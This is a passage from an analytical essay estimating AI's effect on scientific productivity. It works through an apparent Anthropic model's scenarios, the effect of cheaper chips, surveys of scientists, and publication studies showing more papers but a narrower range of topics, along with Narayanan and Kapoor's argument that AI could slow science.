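Chemistry gains least because about 40% of its research hours are physical. The simple formula would give only 2.3x even in the third scenario. Anthropic's model seems to get to 3–4x by letting scientists shift towards whatever has become cheap, for example by analysing each experiment more thoroughly. With an elasticity of substitution of σ between physical and other work, and a laboratory that can move its money freely between them, the gain is

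output = (0.4 + 0.6 × (6/95)^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ))

which comes to 3.3x when σ is 0.5. The size of the gain for laboratory sciences therefore depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments, which the usage records can't show.

The arts' ranking changes the most between scenarios. They gain the least from today's AI, 1.35x, because much of the work is interpretation that a computer can't easily check. But almost none of the work is physical, so with full automation their gain is 15–16x, level with statistics. The arts are held back by AI's ability, which could improve quickly, while chemistry is held back by bench work, which needs robots.

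Press accounts made the first scenario sound larger than it is. 新智元 converts the median of 38% into nearly two days of a five-day week. But Anthropic left out other duties, such as teaching and reviewing, which SciNet estimates take up 63.4% of scientists' time. Saving 38% of the remaining time would save about 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week, a little less than the seven hours that scientists in Google's survey say they already save.

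The model also does not fully account for equipment and materials, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out. If these take 30% of a chemistry laboratory's budget and AI makes them no cheaper, the 3.3x falls to 2.1x. The model does not fully account for the quality of the hypotheses either, so it misses the gain from a higher hit rate. That gain could raise the results for laboratory sciences considerably.

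More output for the same money also doesn't necessarily mean faster results. A department that produces 16 times as much may be running 16 times as many projects, each of which takes as long as before. In a field where each project has to build on the last, that helps much less than finishing each project in a sixteenth of the time.

In Anthropic's survey, about 40% of scientists thought AI would carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64% thought it would by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. OpenAI's often-quoted figure that 98% expect faster discovery came from a hypothetical question (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about half expected AI to bring it forward by three to six years. That is a speed-up of 1.4x to 2.5x,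 similar to Anthropic's first scenario and far below its third.

### Computing power and the missing chip designers

The three studies provide little evidence about AI that designs chips. Most chip designers work for companies that keep their code secret, whereas OpenAI studied academics and Anthropic counted only personal subscriptions. Finding few chip designers in the records would not mean that the Hardware route matters little.

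The evidence on whether scientists need more computing power is better. Codreanu told Gamble that fields that can test their ideas entirely on computers are still limited by access to computing, the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents even as each unit of AI gets cheaper, because agents will take on longer tasks.

In Anthropic's model, cheaper computing would matter most in the third scenario. The ceiling there is about 16x, which is $95 divided by $6, so it would double if better chips halved the cost of AI. Better chips would have almost no effect in the first scenario, because people's wages make up nearly the whole cost.

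| Case | Output at today's AI cost | Output at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI does 52% of the work | 1.95x | 2.01x |
| AI does all non-physical work, 40% is physical | 3.3x | 3.9x |
| AI does all the work | 15.8x | 31.7x |

The table, which uses the two formulas above, suggests that the Hardware route depends on the other routes having already made a lot of progress, since cheaper AI is worth most when AI already does nearly everything. This assumes that scientists can get as much AI as they can pay for. If computing is scarce, better chips would help sooner by letting more scientists use AI. Better software can also cut the cost of AI, as it has in recent years.

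### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records don't rely on people judging their own speed. In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

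Science as a whole became narrower. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws people to questions with plenty of data. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that scientists use AI where a computer can check the result. In Google's survey, about half of the scientists said AI encourages safer projects in their own work, although most also said it gave them more insights from other disciplines.

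The threefold difference in papers does not measure how much AI helps a scientist, because people who adopt new methods early may have larger laboratories, more money and more drive, and would have published more anyway. The data also go back decades, so much of the AI in them is older machine learning used to analyse data, rather than chatbots that write text or propose hypotheses.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, directly examines scientists' use of chatbots. The researchers looked for signs of AI-written text in about two million preprints and followed the same authors over time, which controls for lasting differences between people. After authors began to use a language model, their output rose by about a third on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, and by over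 half on the biology server bioRxiv. Some of the rise may be due to timing, because an author might start using AI just when several projects are ready to write up. Polished, complex writing had also stopped being a sign of good work, and among papers with AI-written text it was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal.

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that producing more papers may not speed up science, and that AI may even slow it down. They observe that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by several measures stayed flat or slowed. If a shortage of papers isn't what limits progress, producing them faster won't help. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Because readers and reviewers have limited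 attention, a flood of papers also makes it harder for unusual ideas to get noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument concerns the Software route. Astronomers who believed that everything circles the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI is very good at this kind of improvement. A learned model can predict so well that nobody feels the need for a better theory. The simulated zebrafish is a small example of this danger, because ERA's programs predicted its activity through statistical shortcuts. But a storm forecast can save lives whether or not it explains the weather, so the argument applies more to basic science than to technology.

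Critics can dispute that science is slowing at all. The evidence for a slowdown includes a well-known 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk, which found that papers and patents had become less "disruptive", meaning that later work was less likely to cite them without also citing what came before. Holst and colleagues replied that much of the decline came from records with missing references, but Park and colleagues still found a decline when they repeated the analysis without those records.

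Mathematics is a stronger counterexample. The number of famous open problems that AI has helped to solve, which is a count of results rather than papers, jumped in 2026. So the bottleneck differs between fields. Faster production has brought faster progress where a computer can check the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for fields in which other people have to read, judge and repeat the work.

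AI may also speed up the reviewing of papers. More than a quarter of OpenAI's scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. Google DeepMind suggests letting reviewers use agents openly, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. But if the same few models write and review papers, reviewers could miss errors the models share.

OpenAI is well placed to measure AI's effect on research much better than any of these studies has. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the first wave of its free plan drew over 13,000 applications, and that a lottery among eligible applicants would fill the first 10,000 places. Lottery winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing their later work would avoid the bias from keen and well-funded scientists adopting AI first. Many of the losers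 probably pay for AI themselves, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Researchers would also have to count confirmed results as well as papers, which could take years in the laboratory sciences.
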